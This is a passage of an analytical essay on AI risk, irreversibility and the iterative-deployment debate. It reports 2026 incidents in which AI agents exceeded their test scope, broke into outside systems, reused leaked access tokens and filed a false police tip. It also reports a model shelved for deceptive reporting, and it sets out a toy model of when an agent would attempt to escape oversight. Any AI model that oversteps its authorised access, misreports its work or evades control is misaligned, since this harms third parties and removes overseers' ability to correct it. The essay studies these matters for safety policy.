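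The mistaken connection was only part of the explanation. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access when testing it, and the model went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's actions affected real people and organisations. OpenAI says that when the institute tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

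In October Anthropic published a report on milder cases, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). For example, Claude had worked around a fee to reach a database and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic called the impact minimal. Rijo points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026) that the report does not give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, so outsiders can't tell how common this behaviour is.

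On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a real killing, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes.

Anthropic told the police about the tip on October 7, 81 days after the model had sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026). Officers then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached the department. It did almost no harm, but only because of the spam filter. Otherwise, detectives might have spent time on an invented lead and a grieving family might have had false hope, and neither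 could have been undone. A shutdown power would not have helped, because nobody knew there was anything to shut down.

Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that new monitoring reliably catches such actions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that blocks an escape attempt before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Blocking the action beforehand is the right approach for a harm like the false tip. Anthropic says its newer tools blocked every case in the October report, but it already knew about those cases, and future cases may look different.

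### Why could people recover from these incidents?

People regained control in all of these cases, and the damage was modest. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that any agent resisted once staff began ending the runs. Detection can also improve. OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the agent that got online in September, compared with weeks in the summer. Supporters of the iterative approach can reasonably see this as a sign that it is working, with small failures leading to better safeguards before a large one occurs.

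We only know about the cases that somebody found, so we could be missing harmful actions by agents that left little trace. Anthropic's January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. The search of 481 million transcripts makes a serious undiscovered case at Anthropic less likely, but it isn't evidence about companies that have not looked.

A bigger reason is that the agents were not trying hard to persist. They were trying to get test answers, and a system that was trying to stay hidden would not have crashed its host's server by overloading it. They regained access after the July clean-up, but apparently to continue their tasks. OpenAI does not report that they copied their weights elsewhere. When staff finally looked, the agents were still running on OpenAI's machines, and ending the runs was enough to stop them.

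A system trying to escape could have done much more in 54 days, though it might still have failed to access its own weights or find hardware to run them. The incidents don't show whether it would have succeeded, because no agent tried. They are good evidence that people can stop current systems once they notice a problem, but weak evidence about systems that would use the delay to escape.

The delay looks easier to fix. OpenAI already had a monitor that checks models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not switched it on for these tests. OpenAI estimates that the version in use by August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, because by then OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring. An alert also only helps if it reaches someone who understands it, and one team at OpenAI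 had seen warning signs in May.

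## How much extra caution does irreversibility justify?

After the incidents of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic could end the runs, change the passwords and try again. The argument for putting prevention first concerns failures after which no one can try again. Economists began studying irreversible choices in the 1970s, typically asking whether to build on wild land before anyone knew how much people would later value it. They found that a permanent step can have a hidden disadvantage, because whoever takes it gives up the chance to decide later with better information. How much this matters depends on what people would learn by waiting, and sometimes it doesn't matter at all.

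### The value of deciding later

*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) gave the classic version of the argument. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates it using a tract of land that someone can develop now, later or never. Development is permanent. Nobody knows today whether the land will be worth more wild or developed, but the answer will be clear by the time the later choice has to be made.

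Cost-benefit analysts used to replace the uncertain future benefits with their average and pick the choice with the highest total, as Fisher admits to having done himself. That method ignores the fact that an owner who leaves the land alone can choose again once the answer is known. Let *B* be the benefit of leaving the land wild in the first period. Let *W* and *D* be its later benefits if it is wild or developed, and let E stand for the average over everything that might turn out to be true. If the owner will learn the answer before choosing again, leaving the land alone is worth

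*B* + E[max(*W*, *D*)]

If the owner will learn nothing, it is worth only

*B* + max(E[*W*], E[*D*])

The quasi-option value is the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it. It can't be negative, because an owner who knows *W* and *D* can always make the choice they would have made without knowing them, and will sometimes make a better one. It is zero if nothing the owner could learn would change the decision.

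Arrow and Fisher called their idea "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from an older "option value" that depends on people disliking risk. In their version, even someone indifferent to risk has a reason to wait for useful information. Fisher also shows that the idea is mathematically the same as one from business economics, in which a firm can build a factory this year or wait until it knows next year's prices.

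The French economist Claude Henry published a closely related result in 1974, now known as the irreversibility effect. As Rauchs and Willinger describe it in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (1996), a rational person who expects more information before a later choice will take a less irreversible position today. They tested this on volunteers, whose choices strongly supported it.

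### An invented example

Suppose a company has an AI system that would earn $10 billion in each of two periods if it is safe. There is a 10% chance that it is dangerous, in which case deploying it in either period causes an irreversible loss totaling $150 billion. The numbers are invented.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 150 | 3 |
| Wait, learn the truth, deploy only if safe | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 | 9 |
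| Wait, learn nothing, deploy anyway | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 150 | −6 |
| Wait, learn nothing, never deploy | 0 | 0 |

If the company would learn the truth by waiting, waiting is worth 9, which is more than deploying now. If it would learn nothing, its best choice in the second period is to leave the system switched off, so waiting is worth 0, which is less than deploying now. The quasi-option value is the difference, 9 − 0 = 9.

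The company should pay up to 6 for a test that reveals the truth, rather than only the option value. Without the test, it would deploy now and expect 3; with the test, it would expect 9. Hanemann's *Information and the concept of option value* (1989) distinguishes the option value from the value of information in the whole decision, which is 6 here.

Waiting isn't always the better choice, even when the test is perfect. If the chance of danger is *p*, waiting gives up 10 with probability 1 − *p* and avoids a loss of 150 with probability *p*. The expected gain and loss from waiting are equal when 10(1 − *p*) = 150*p*, or *p* = 6.25%. Below that, the company should deploy at once, even though the possible loss is permanent and waiting would show whether the danger is real.

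Real tests also miss some dangerous systems. Suppose the test never fails a safe system but catches a dangerous one with probability *d*. Waiting and deploying only after a pass is then worth 9 − 15(1 − *d*). This exceeds the 3 from deploying now only if the test catches more than 60% of dangerous systems. If it catches fewer than 40%, a pass is too weak a reassurance to justify deploying in the second period, so the test is worthless.

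Now give the company a shutdown that limits the loss to 15 when it works, which it does with probability 0.8. The expected loss from a dangerous system falls from 150 to 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 150 = 42. Deploying now is then worth

0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 42 = 13.8

This is better than waiting for a perfect test. Deploying now with a shutdown of reliability *s* is worth 3 + 13.5*s*, and waiting is worth 9, so deploying now is better when *s* is above 6 ÷ 13.5, or about 44%.

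A shutdown can therefore substitute for delay, and in this example even a mediocre one is enough. But the shutdown has to work on a dangerous system, where it could fail much more often than in a drill. The low break-even point also depends on the loss being only 150.

### When more information does not favour waiting

In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked whether expecting better information always makes people keep their options open. He compared decisions that differed only in how much the person would learn before choosing again.

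For an all-or-nothing choice like the company's, the answer is yes. Someone who has already committed can't use new information, so better information leaves the value of committing unchanged and can only raise the value of waiting.

Epstein also considered a planner deciding how much farmland to pave for highways. Here too, the planner should pave less today if better information is coming, but only if that information could help show whether the planner will later wish there were more farmland or want to pave more. Similarly, a safety test gives a company no reason to wait if the company would release the model whatever the result.

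When the choice is how much to do, expecting to learn more does not always justify more caution. In Epstein's example, someone divides their wealth between spending now, which is irreversible, and saving for an uncertain return. If they will soon know more about the return, they have a reason to save more, so that they have money available to use the information. But better information also makes the future less worrying, which is a reason to spend more now.

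Which reason is stronger depends on the person's relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra money loses its value as they get richer. They save more if it is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the information has no effect. Economists commonly use values of 1 or more, so the exception matters in practice.

Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found a similar condition for products whose use might cause harm later, such as fuels that emit greenhouse gases. The prospect of scientific progress justifies earlier prevention only if people's "prudence", their tendency to save more when the future is riskier, is more than twice their aversion to risk. For the preferences in Epstein's savings example, this again means a relative risk aversion below 1. *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking* (2007) is more favourable to caution. It reports that the effect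 holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are very reluctant to shift consumption from one period to another.

In another of Epstein's cases, a firm has to order machines before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can easily replace machines, expecting better information about the price is a reason to order fewer machines. If workers are of little use without machines, it can be a reason to order more, because otherwise the firm couldn't take advantage of a high price. Governments that expect to learn more about dangerous AI might likewise have reason to spend money now on what they would need to act on that knowledge, such as trained inspectors.

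Publishing a model's weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so the theory clearly supports extra caution there if people are likely to learn more soon. It gives much less guidance on how quickly a company should expand a service that it can still withdraw.

All of this assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone acts, which Hanemann's *Quasi-Option Value* (1985) calls "independent learning". Laboratory research on a model might produce such information. But if people can find out how a system behaves only by deploying it, they learn nothing by waiting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows that the irreversibility effect can disappear when only an irreversible commitment produces new information, and illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms. Supporters of learning through deployment make a similar argument, but usually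 about releases small enough to undo.

### What the precautionary principle requires

Governments adopted a rule about irreversible harm before anyone thought of applying it to AI. Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), states facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to prevent environmental degradation.

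This principle is weaker than many people on both sides assume. It covers threats of serious *or* irreversible damage, so serious damage that can be reversed is enough. There must be a threat, but nobody has to prove that the harm will happen. The principle rules out uncertainty as an excuse for inaction, but it does not require any particular measure. A government can still reject a measure because it would not work or would cost too much. States also need only apply the approach "according to their capabilities". The text does not cover AI, so anyone who applies it to AI is arguing by analogy.

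In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2002) considers this version sensible but objects to stronger ones, which would forbid an activity until somebody had shown it to be safe. Taken literally, such a rule would also forbid banning the activity, because nobody can show that a ban is safe. A ban on medical AI, for example, might delay a treatment that would have saved lives.

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein replaces the strong version of the precautionary principle with two narrower principles. When a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should be willing to pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case.

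The first principle is Arrow and Fisher's argument in legal form, and it sets a spending limit. In the invented example, a regulator who cared about the same gains and losses as the company should spend up to 6 on a perfect test.

The second is harder to apply, because it doesn't specify how strict the special precautions should be. The most cautious rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Under that rule, the company would never deploy without proof of safety, even if the shutdown worked 99.9% of the time or the chance of danger were one in a billion, because a loss of 150 would still be possible. Few people would run a hospital or an airline that way, so anyone who favours special precautions still has to decide how much risk to accept.

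### Delay can also be irreversible

Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible, because time runs in only one direction. To be useful, the term has to refer either to the value of staying flexible or to the loss of something unique. Both can also count against delaying AI. Someone who dies of cancer a year before a cure arrives has lost something as unique and permanent as someone killed by AI.

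In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) expects that safe superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) could cure most diseases and reverse ageing. Without it, about 170,000 people die every day, so he compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient with severe heart disease who will die without treatment.

His simplest model gives people alive today 40 more years on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence succeeds and keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, launching still raises average life expectancy as long as

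(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. If success added only 20 years instead, the limit would be one in three.

But people can also delay a launch, instead of launching today or never. When Bostrom lets safety research reduce the risk over time, some delay is often best, usually less than ten years. The best delay is shorter if safety research progresses very fast, because the danger is soon gone, or very slowly, because waiting achieves little. He expects safety research to go fastest just after a superintelligent system exists, when researchers can study the system itself. So for many settings of his model, the best plan is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deployment.

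Another version of the model includes safety tests, which a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is then for the developer to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing, rather than fix a date in advance. This is the same reasoning as Arrow and Fisher's.

Bostrom's numbers probably overstate the harm of short delays, though. He assumes a constant death rate and an average of 40 remaining years of life, which together imply that one person in 40 dies each year. But his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly one in 130 of the world's 8.2 billion people. The actual rate is lower because most people won't die until they are old. So in the first few years of a delay, fewer than a third as many people would die as the model assumes.

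In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, proposed slowing AI research so that superintelligence would not arrive until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Suppose, very generously, that it would otherwise arrive in 2030 and immediately end all death. At today's death rate, about 620 million people, or 7.6% of the population, would die during the ten-year delay. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of everyone dying by about 7.6 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, it would have to reduce that chance by about 22 points.

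Someone who puts the original risk at 5% should reject the delay under either figure, because the delay would have to remove more risk than exists. Someone who puts it at 30% might accept the delay under the first figure, but would have to be very confident in safety research to accept it under the second.

Rules to slow AI can also be hard to undo. Bostrom warns that a temporary pause could become a permanent ban, or that the powers created to enforce it could push a society towards totalitarian rule. Chips and algorithms might also keep improving during the pause, and AI might then advance dangerously fast when it ended. Delay can also remove options. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* notes that people who wait sometimes miss the period when acting would have worked. For instance, a careful company that paused alone might lose its influence over how the technology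 developed.

These are good reasons to write rules that expire unless legislators renew them, and to state in advance what evidence would end a pause. But a bad law is still easier to reverse than the publication of a dangerous model's weights, because a legislature can repeal a ban, even if that takes years. Repeal wouldn't bring back people who died during the ban, so it would limit the harm from a mistake without undoing all of it.

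### When nobody is left to learn

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that humanity can't manage existential risks by trial and error. An existential catastrophe destroys humanity or its long-term potential, so it would leave either nobody to learn from it or only survivors who could no longer use the lesson. Aviation safety engineers, by contrast, can study a crash and improve the next aircraft.

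Ord's point changes the invented example in two ways. First, it increases the size of the loss. If the loss were 15,000 instead of 150, waiting for a perfect test would be better than deploying now whenever the chance of danger was above about 0.07%, rather than 6.25%. If the chance of danger were still 10%, deploying now would be better only if a shutdown that limited the loss to 15 worked at least 99.5% of the time, rather than 44%. The loss is irreversible in both cases, so the extra caution comes entirely from its size.

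The size of the loss from extinction depends heavily on whether future generations count. Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who are already alive. In the version he posted for online discussion, he stresses that the best timing overall would also depend on other important factors. He argued in 2003 that once we also count people who might live later, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" under present circumstances, and a calculation that leaves out future people is unlikely to persuade him.

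If future people matter enough, deaths during the delay barely affect the calculation, and the main risk of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* weighs this danger against the extra time to make deployment safer. Suppose that other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance of ending humanity each year, another invented figure. If superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well today, waiting a year is worthwhile if it raises that chance above about 90.1%. For someone who counts only people alive today, the chance would have to rise to about 90.7%. People who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree about a delay because they value future lives differently.

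If a possible loss is large enough, almost any probability above zero seems to justify almost any precaution, even against an invented danger. The same reasoning can also be used against a permanent ban on superintelligence, since the ban might itself destroy much of humanity's potential. Large stakes are a reason to examine small probabilities carefully, but they can't replace evidence that a danger is real.

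Irreversibility also limits what people can learn by waiting. Nobody can observe an extinction and then adjust the estimate, so people have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests and smaller failures. With a loss of 15,000, an imperfect test would have to catch more than 99.4% of dangerous systems before it made sense to deploy one that passed. That standard is very hard to meet if a system might behave well only while people are testing it. If no test can meet it, a short delay alone helps little, and the company has to keep the system switched off until somebody invents a better test or a way to reduce the loss.

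## Can AI be made safe by learning from mistakes?

Supporters of the iterative approach think people would be able to learn from all but very few AI failures. Engineers made lifts and electrical wiring much safer by fixing failures as they appeared, without foreseeing every danger. Critics mostly agree that this works for ordinary failures. They worry about one particular failure, in which an AI system becomes able to defeat the people who would correct it.

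### OpenAI's case for small steps

OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most kinds of work, to arrive in a single leap from toy problems to transforming the world. According to OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, developers facing such a leap could only practise for that moment and would have reason to treat even weak systems with great caution. OpenAI says this is why it initially withheld GPT-2, an early text generator, in 2019. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, where the lessons from releasing each one can make later ones safer. OpenAI calls this policy of gradual release iterative deployment.

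Miles Brundage, who helped plan the GPT-2 release and has since left OpenAI, disputes the history. He said publicly that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each step, so the launch was already iterative (Fortune, 2025). If he is right, caution is compatible with iteration, since a developer can move in steps and still make the first ones very small.

Iteration is attractive mainly because real use exposes problems that nobody thought to test for. In 2026 some OpenAI staff used a model trained for very long tasks, and it failed in ways that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access, turned the failures into new tests, started monitoring the model's whole sequence of actions, and then restored limited access. But a developer can learn only from the failures it notices.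 OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its own agents to the attack on Hugging Face, a failure it had missed for weeks.

OpenAI learned from the attack and built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether the model goes beyond the target it is authorised to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the public product, did so 48% of the time. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the newer model never did.

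On November 18, 2026, OpenAI set out its current approach in *Managing frontier AI risk*. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, describes its three stages in detail. Models begin in isolated research environments. Staff then use them for real work, giving them access to the internet, company messages and source code. Finally, OpenAI offers them to the public. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of the model and its safeguards.

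OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring during research because it can't yet count on alignment alone to prevent harm. Alignment, which means getting a system to do what its developers intend, matters more at later stages, when the model needs wider access to be useful. This approach differs noticeably from that of 2025, when OpenAI stressed what it could learn from public use. By late 2026, it regarded the move from isolated research to use by its own staff as a large change in risk.

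The September escape illustrates what the new approach can and can't do. An agent in training reached an outside chatbot through a fault in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring caught this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞, so most of the two and a half hours before the stop came after that check began. Training then paused until October 1, and OpenAI added two independent barriers.

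OpenAI does not claim that every mistake will be fixable. Even in 2025 it called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive". Its September 2026 paper, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, goes further. It would require developers to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, before continuing it. It also concedes that it will be hard for such documents to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the next system will always be much like the last.

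The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) questioned this idea from the start. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI’s “How we think about safety and alignment”* criticizes OpenAI for being unclear about what "continuous" progress meant and for relying on unproven assumptions in its plan for superintelligence.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defended the iterative approach more broadly in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean that people will probably adopt AI gradually, through institutions that can shape how it is used, and that nobody needs to treat it as a new species. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples.

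Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends heavily on the delay between inventing a technology and using it. Factories took decades to get much benefit from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and reorganise work. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool from the medical software company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own checks but missed about two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Doctors could discover the failure because the tool advised them rather than replacing them.

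Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from the power people give it. They expect organisations to demand reliable work on minor tasks before putting an AI in charge of major ones, which would expose early any system that took instructions absurdly literally. They favour controls that operate outside the model, such as audits, and strict limits on what each program may access.

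On policy, they prefer resilience over what they call nonproliferation. Resilience means preparing before a harm occurs so that it does less damage, for instance by repairing weak software before attackers find it. Nonproliferation means keeping powerful AI in few hands. They argue that nonproliferation gets harder to enforce as models become cheaper to build, and that it makes society fragile because so much depends on a few companies not failing.

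The events of 2026 count against part of this argument. OpenAI never planned to release the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The model did that damage without any hospital or bank adopting it, so slow adoption gave no protection. The agents also used their hacking ability to obtain access that people had not given them, which weakens the distinction between capability and power. But OpenAI responded with barriers and monitors outside the model, much as Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

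Resilience can't help a society recover from something that destroys it. Narayanan and Kapoor know this, but they regard a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI as too speculative to justify restrictions that would make other risks worse, so their disagreement with the critics is largely about probability. The practical disagreement is also easy to exaggerate, because better backups for a power grid would help whether the attacker was a criminal or an escaped AI agent.

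### What aviation's record depends on

People often cite aviation as proof that an industry can become safe by learning from its mistakes. The Comet, the first jet airliner, shows how this works and how it can go wrong. In January 1954 a Comet broke up over the Mediterranean, killing all 35 people on board. The airline grounded its Comets, engineers fixed everything they suspected, and flights resumed in March. Just over two weeks later another Comet broke up, killing 21. Investigators then put a fuselage in a tank of water and pressurised it repeatedly until it split, which showed that the cause was metal fatigue. Manufacturers everywhere could use that finding in their next aircraft.

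The first repair failed because engineers had not found the cause. OpenAI made a similar mistake in July 2026, when it rebuilt a server without understanding why its agents were using it.

Several things made the second repair possible. Nobody could overlook a missing airliner. Each crash killed the people on one aircraft, so engineers, airlines and other passengers could still benefit from the lesson. The investigators worked for the public and published what they found. International rules now state that accident investigations exist to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, which gives people a reason to be honest with investigators.

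Regulators could also ground aircraft to give engineers time to fix a fault. They let the Boeing 737 MAX keep flying after one crashed in October 2018, and a second crash killed 157 people the following March. They then grounded the aircraft worldwide. The US grounding lasted 20 months, and the planes did not become faster or harder to control while engineers worked on them.

AI companies can reproduce some of these conditions. OpenAI had two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, write their own reports on the July attack. It also lets any employee propose an incident for publication. If staff disagree, its internal safety group decides whether to publish, a choice an airline doesn't have about a crash. Detection is also less reliable than in aviation, since 81 days passed between Claude's false tip to the police and Anthropic's call to them. Copies of a model can also work together,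 unlike aircraft with the same faulty part.

Aviation becomes safer by learning from accidents, but it also does a great deal to prevent them. A manufacturer has to satisfy regulators that a new airliner is safe before it carries paying passengers.

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, made the opposing argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that people need to get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system capable enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. Their methods must already work by then, because a failure would leave nobody to try again.

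Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He suggests that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence within months. But he objects that people usually learn what belongs in such a textbook by failing many times. He also expects many of superintelligence's problems to be absent from weaker systems, so practice on those systems would leave researchers unprepared.

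Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, developed this in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They divide history into a time before AI could kill everyone, which is the only time engineers can test their methods, and a time after, when those methods have to work. They compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground but can't bring back for repair after launch.

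Engineers can send new software to a space probe only while it can receive their signals. In 1982, controllers sent a faulty command to Viking 1, a lander that had worked on Mars for six years. The command disrupted the pointing of the lander's antenna, and they never regained contact. They had made successful corrections for six years, but they couldn't correct this mistake because it had broken the link they needed to send another command.

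The philosopher Joe Carlsmith examined the phrase in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024). Part of the claim is true by definition, for the reason Ord gave, and applies equally to a large enough asteroid. It doesn't follow that people can learn nothing beforehand, or that the critical try is likely to fail. A single fall from a footbridge over a gorge could be fatal, but most people cross without difficulty.

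Carlsmith also asks whether there has to be such a moment at all. He ties it to the first time AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried, and distinguishes four ways this could happen:

- one system could take over by itself;
- several systems could do it by coordinating;
- many systems could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power at about the same time;
- the same could happen over a longer period.

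He thinks people could plausibly avoid ever putting one system in the first position, and that they should try. Avoiding the others would be harder if superhuman agents worked throughout the economy. The agents' message board in the July attack supports his caution, since it shows that spreading work across many agents doesn't guarantee that each acts alone.

### Would weaker systems give a warning?

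Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepts that the first critical try has to succeed but argues that researchers can learn from earlier failures, by deliberately producing small versions of an alignment problem and seeing which remedies work. He also warns that nothing will force developers to solve the problem before they build the next system.

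The July attack looks like the sort of useful warning Christiano had in mind, because OpenAI turned it into a test and the next major model did far better on it. This is evidence against the claim that we learn nothing from weaker systems.

But a system might behave well only because misbehaving would fail. Suppose an agent would gain 100 by escaping human control, lose 20 if it tried and failed, and get 0 if it didn't try. If its chance of success is *p*, trying is worth

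100*p* − 20(1 − *p*)

This is positive only when *p* is above one in six. If the agent's chance of success rose gradually from 1% to 5% and then 15%, its developers would see only good behaviour, but at 17% it would try to escape. Its goals would not have changed, and its abilities would have grown smoothly. So even if OpenAI is right that progress is continuous, behaviour could change suddenly.

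The numbers are invented, and the example assumes an agent that wants to escape and knows its own chances. Real agents are much worse at judging their situation, as the Hugging Face attackers' mistake about the grader showed. A clumsy system that wanted to escape would probably try too early and get caught, which would be a useful warning. Researchers can also prompt early attempts by giving a system a fake opportunity to escape. Both kinds of warning become less likely as systems get better at judging their chances and recognising tests, so the warnings are most likely to come from systems that are still easy to stop. People would have to act on those warnings without waiting for clearer ones.

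### When does iteration work?

Learning from failure works when people notice the failure, survive it, learn something that applies to the next system, and can make the fix in time. The table compares three cases on these conditions.

| Condition | Airliners | AI agents in 2026 | A system that could defeat its overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People notice the failure | Almost always, within hours | Within minutes in one case, after months in others | Perhaps only once it has succeeded |
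| Enough people survive to respond | Yes | Yes, and the damage has been modest | Not guaranteed |
| The lesson applies to the next system | Usually, because materials behave the same way | Partly | Unclear, because success is now possible |
| The fix arrives in time everywhere | Regulators can ground a fleet | Yes for models on the developer's machines, no for downloaded weights | Only if people still control the machines |

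The last condition depends on how quickly harm grows. Harm that doubles every week will have doubled if somebody stops it after one week, but will have grown 256-fold if they need eight. More generally, harm that doubles every *d* days grows by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*) in *t* days.

Harm that doubled weekly would have grown about 210-fold in the 54 days between an agent first getting online and OpenAI ending the July test runs. The actual damage did not grow like this, which is one reason people could still repair most of it. Even harm that doubled every hour would have grown less than sixfold during the two and a half hours in September.

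Exponential growth eventually stops because an agent runs out of money or easy targets, but until then, responding faster may not be enough. If a company halves its response time while harm starts doubling twice as quickly, it is no better off. Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions to slow everything down, while people who expect recursive self-improvement think the doubling time could become very short. Much of the argument about iteration depends on which of them is right, and the incidents so far provide little evidence either way.

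### Correction before release

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks. According to Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, it did worse than its predecessor on two tests, which measured whether it stayed within its authorised scope and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, reports that it also used outside services beyond its assignment without asking permission.

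This example shows why testing is useful. OpenAI found the problem when the only consequence was a delayed product, and it accepted the delay in a very competitive market. The decision didn't stop releases, though. By the next day, *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* (Wheatley, 2026) was reporting on a cheaper related model.

The problem came back, which is less reassuring. GPT-6 Astra scored perfectly on the test based on the July attack, but within a month its intended successor was exceeding its authorised scope more often. Although the two results may come from different tests, developers can't assume that a fix in one model will carry over to the next.

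We also can't infer from the decision how many dangerous models the tests would miss. They caught one that misbehaved during OpenAI's testing, but a model that recognised the tests and behaved well would have passed. Holding back a release also doesn't protect anyone from what a model does inside the company, where GPT-6.1 Astra was already running.

Outsiders can't check the decision either. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed it in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said such choices should not depend on a company's voluntary process. He also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reviews new models, wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) that it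 "seems pretty misaligned to me". This is one reviewer's opinion, but it is the kind of result Barez warned about.

Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems at City St George's in London, told the Science Media Centre that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. That seems right for known faults, but Volkswagen's diesel cars are a closer comparison for hidden ones. They passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test and cut pollution only then. Outside researchers found the difference by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Testing whether an AI system would escape under ordinary conditions is harder, because a fully realistic test would have to give it a real chance to escape.

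## Should policy set limits that must not be crossed?

If a fully realistic escape test is too dangerous to run, developers could agree to stop well before escape becomes possible. An irreversibility threshold is a stated capability, event or level of risk that policy treats as a line not to be crossed, because nobody could undo the consequences. Campaigners call these thresholds red lines. Most of the lines AI companies have set for themselves are weaker, because a company may cross them once it has suitable safeguards.

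### Four kinds of limit

A capability limit applies to what a system could do, even if it has never done it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "Critical" level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. A developer can act on such a limit before anyone gets hurt. But the limit also applies to systems that would never have misused the ability.

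Limits on behaviour apply to what a system actually does. OpenAI adopted one after the attack on Hugging Face, as it explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). If its monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is a sensible way to handle doubt, but it takes effect only after the system misbehaves, so it can't prevent a catastrophe that is the system's first serious misbehaviour.

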